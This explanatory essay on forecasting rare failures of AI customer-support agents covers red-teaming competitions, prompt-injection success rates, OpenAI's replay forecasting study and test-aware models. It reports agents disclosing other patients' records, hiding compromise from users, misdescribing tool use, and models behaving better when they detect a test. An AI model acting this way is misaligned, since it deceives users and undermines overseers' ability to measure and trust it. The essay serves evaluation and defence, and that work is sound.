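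*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) proposes a way to predict failures too rare to appear in a test. Counting failures treats a query that almost got a bad answer the same as one that never would. The method instead estimates how likely each test query is to produce the bad answer, then uses those probabilities to predict the highest one among far more queries. It still relies on the test queries resembling future ones. For an airline, queries about past bookings would be a poor guide to what passengers ask when a volcano closes the airspace.

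### Customers who keep trying

An attack that works once in 200 tries looks like a minor problem in a test report. Someone who makes 500 independent tries will succeed at least once with probability

1 − 0.995⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 92%

A limit of ten tries per account reduces that to about 5%, but an attacker with 50 accounts can raise it back to 92%. A limit therefore works better if each account requires a real booking or a verified identity.

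Public competitions show what large numbers of persistent people can do. In spring 2025, almost 2,000 participants attacked AI agents for a share of $171,800 in prizes. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) reports about 1.8 million attempts and more than 62,000 successes. The agents ran on 22 models in 44 simulated deployments with simulated tools. In one deployment, a user got a medical assistant to disclose another patient's records. Participants broke every model repeatedly and elicited every type of forbidden behaviour.

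The successes amount to about 3.4% of attempts. Zou and colleagues give a higher average, 12.7%, because they divide by user sessions. Both figures are valid, but anyone comparing attack success rates has to check what each is a percentage of. The rate also varied widely by route. Attacks typed directly into the chat succeeded in 5.7% of sessions, and attacks planted in outside material succeeded in 27.1%. A support agent that reads incoming emails or reviews is exposed to both kinds of attack.

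The organisers selected strong attacks from the competition and replayed them on 19 models. With one attack per forbidden behaviour, models failed on 20–60% of the behaviours. With ten attacks per behaviour, most models failed on nearly all of them. These results fairly represent attackers who already have a collection of proven attacks, but few customers have one.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives more detail on the later, 13-model competition that NIST analysed. The competition used only planted text, and in most scenarios the agent also had to hide from its user that anything had gone wrong. In these simulated settings, success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. For every model, successes grew roughly in proportion to attempts, with no sign that the attackers were running out of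 ideas.

The 92% calculation would still be wrong for Claude Opus 4.5, even though its rate was 0.5%. Participants made about 12,000 attempts on it but succeeded at only 13 of 37 targets. If every target had been equally easy and had received an equal share of the attempts, they would have succeeded at about 30. The 0.5% average therefore combines some targets that were fairly easy with others that nobody reached. An airline should want to know which of its own rules are easy to break, which a single average doesn't show.

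When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same models, many failed. So if an engineer can't reproduce an attack that worked in a test, the weakness may still be there.

Both competitions made attacking easier than in real life. In the second, participants could read the whole conversation beforehand and knew which action they had to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their rates an upper bound for single-turn attacks, not an estimate of how often real attacks succeed. Some of the models have also improved since. In the replay, previously successful attacks worked 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro.

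### Predictions checked against real use

OpenAI has compared predictions made before a model's release with what the model did afterwards. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, removed the last answer and had the new model write a replacement. An LLM judge then looked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about the use of a tool. After the release, the same judge examined the new model's real conversations. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026.

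The researchers compared this replay method with a set of adversarial prompts, which OpenAI had chosen because they made earlier models misbehave. In the 13 cases where the rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least half, the replay correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 12 times. The adversarial prompts did so 7 times, about as often as guessing would. Thirteen cases are few, but the result fits the arithmetic above, since prompts chosen for their difficulty are a poor guide to ordinary traffic.

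OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the replay's estimates were typically off from the actual rates by a factor of 1.5. If the actual rate were 10 in 100,000, a typical estimate would be about 7 or 15. Some errors were much larger. The replay predicted that GPT-5.4 would use a browser tool as a calculator while presenting this as a search in 1.7 of 100,000 answers. The actual rate was 35.2 in 100,000, about 21 times as high.

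Replay also predicted GPT-5.4's misbehaviour rates no better overall than assuming they would match the previous model's. Replay was closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and its advantage appeared mainly where the rate had changed a lot. An airline making a small update might therefore do well to use last month's failure rate as its starting estimate. It has more reason to replay conversations when it introduces a new model or tool.

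Most of the largest errors came from differences between the replay environment and the real one, not from changes in what users asked. Tools are a particular problem because their results change over time. If the airline replays a conversation from March, the seat the passenger wanted will no longer be available. The airline would need to restore the booking data as it was in March or have another model imitate the booking system. OpenAI tried the second approach with its employees' coding agents. When the imitating model had access to the original tool results and the code as it was at the time, a model trying to tell the imitation from the real thing did about as well as chance.

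The study is only indirect evidence about customer support. It excluded business accounts and traffic through OpenAI's API, which a company would normally use to build its own support agent. The forecast and the outcome also both relied on the same kind of judge, so both would miss any failure that it cannot detect.

A deployer could use the method on its own logs, subject to its privacy rules. Outsiders usually have no such logs, so OpenAI tested a public collection of chatbot conversations as a substitute. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44. An airline launching its first AI agent would also have no logs of AI conversations. It could replay transcripts of customers' chats with human staff, although people may write differently to a machine.

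Replaying old conversations cannot replace red-teaming. In OpenAI's experiments, replay could not measure misbehaviour that occurred less than about once in 200,000 messages. Old conversations also would not contain a trick that fraudsters start using next month.

### Models that recognise a test

Williams and colleagues also used real conversations because some models can detect that they are in a test, and may behave better than they would with customers. Fortune (2025) reported that about 13% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's transcripts from an automated assessment included comments that the conversation might be a test, especially when the scenario was strange. Anthropic concluded that it needed more realistic scenarios.

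Evidence from 2026 has not settled how large the effect is. Forkast reports that the safety lab Apollo Research found GPT-5.6 Sol mentioning that it was being tested for alignment in 16% of samples, down from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. Apollo warned that the lower figure could mean the newer model noticed less often or just mentioned it less. In September, OpenAI cautioned in its safety report, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), that the absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings, and that readers should consider it together with the findings on test awareness.

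How much a test understates the real failure rate depends on how often the model recognises that it is being tested. Suppose an agent fails in 1% of real conversations but never fails when it knows it is being tested. If it recognises 20% of test conversations, the test will show a failure rate of 0.8%, which is close enough for most purposes. If it recognises 95%, the test will show 0.05%, and a test of 1,500 conversations would have almost an even chance of finding no failures.

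Whether the model treats a conversation as a test matters most when a support agent has to use judgement, such as when deciding whether to accept a customer's story or follow a suspicious notice. It matters much less when the fault lies outside the model. A look-up tool that opens anyone's booking will do so either way, and a model that retrieves an outdated fare page usually cannot detect the error. A model that treats a conversation as a test may also become too cautious, in which case the test would exaggerate how often the agent refuses honest customers.

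Test results seem to predict real behaviour better when the test conversations are realistic. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labelled real traffic as a test 5.4% of the time and replayed traffic 5.1% of the time. It identified traditional tests almost every time, but those were mostly artificial coding tasks, which are very different from customer conversations such as refund requests. A model that can identify a test when asked also may not notice one unprompted and act on it.

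The airline can run a similar check by mixing test conversations with real ones, removing personal data and asking the agent's model which are which. If the model can identify the test conversations, the testers should look for what distinguishes them, perhaps passengers named Test or customers who always write in complete sentences. The airline can also put the same harmless questions to the staging copy and the live agent. A difference in the answers might have other causes, such as different settings, but the airline would want to find those too.

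### Is red-teaming just for show?

The best-known criticism comes from *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), which reviewed published methods and practices along with public comments to NIST, and found no agreement on what red-teaming should cover, how to organise it or how to judge the results. Companies can use the term for anything from an afternoon of typing rude questions to months of attacks on a complete system. The paper argues that using red-teaming as a catch-all answer to regulators' concerns about safety "verges on security theater".

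Majumdar and colleagues add that red-teaming is only for show if nobody tracks the findings, ranks them, fixes the faults and checks the fixes. They also think most AI red teams start too late, after the system has been built. A red team could question the airline's plans before anyone builds the agent, for example by asking whether passengers need an AI to change a booking when a web form would do. They note that real attacks are often simpler than those in academic papers, so a team that spends its time on ingenious attacks may miss the simple ones that customers will try.

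Both criticisms come with remedies. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* lists questions for anyone planning a test, such as who the imagined attacker is, what the team is testing and what will happen to the results. Majumdar and colleagues want teams to test the whole system, from the first idea to its retirement. For a support agent, the whole system would include the booking tools, the help pages and the employees who take over difficult conversations.

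The criticism is strongest when a company uses a test as proof of safety. A customer learns almost nothing from "We red-teamed our chatbot" without the number of attempts, the version tested, the failures found and the result of the retest. Published accounts, including most of Singapore's case studies, often omit these details. A company may have good reasons to leave them out, but outsiders then can't distinguish a serious test from a superficial one.

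Testing can be useful even when it doesn't predict how often real customers will cause a failure. Tenable's testers got other customers' card numbers from their demonstration AI travel agent. That finding didn't give a failure rate, but a builder who sees it can restrict the agent's look-up tool, which makes customers safer however many people would have tried the same thing.

An airline that also wants to predict failure rates could write down before launch how often it expects each kind of failure in the first month, then compare those forecasts with what live monitoring finds. Williams and colleagues likewise fixed their main GPT-5.4 forecasts before looking at the results from real use. Repeating the comparison over several releases would show the airline which of its tests should influence the decision to launch.
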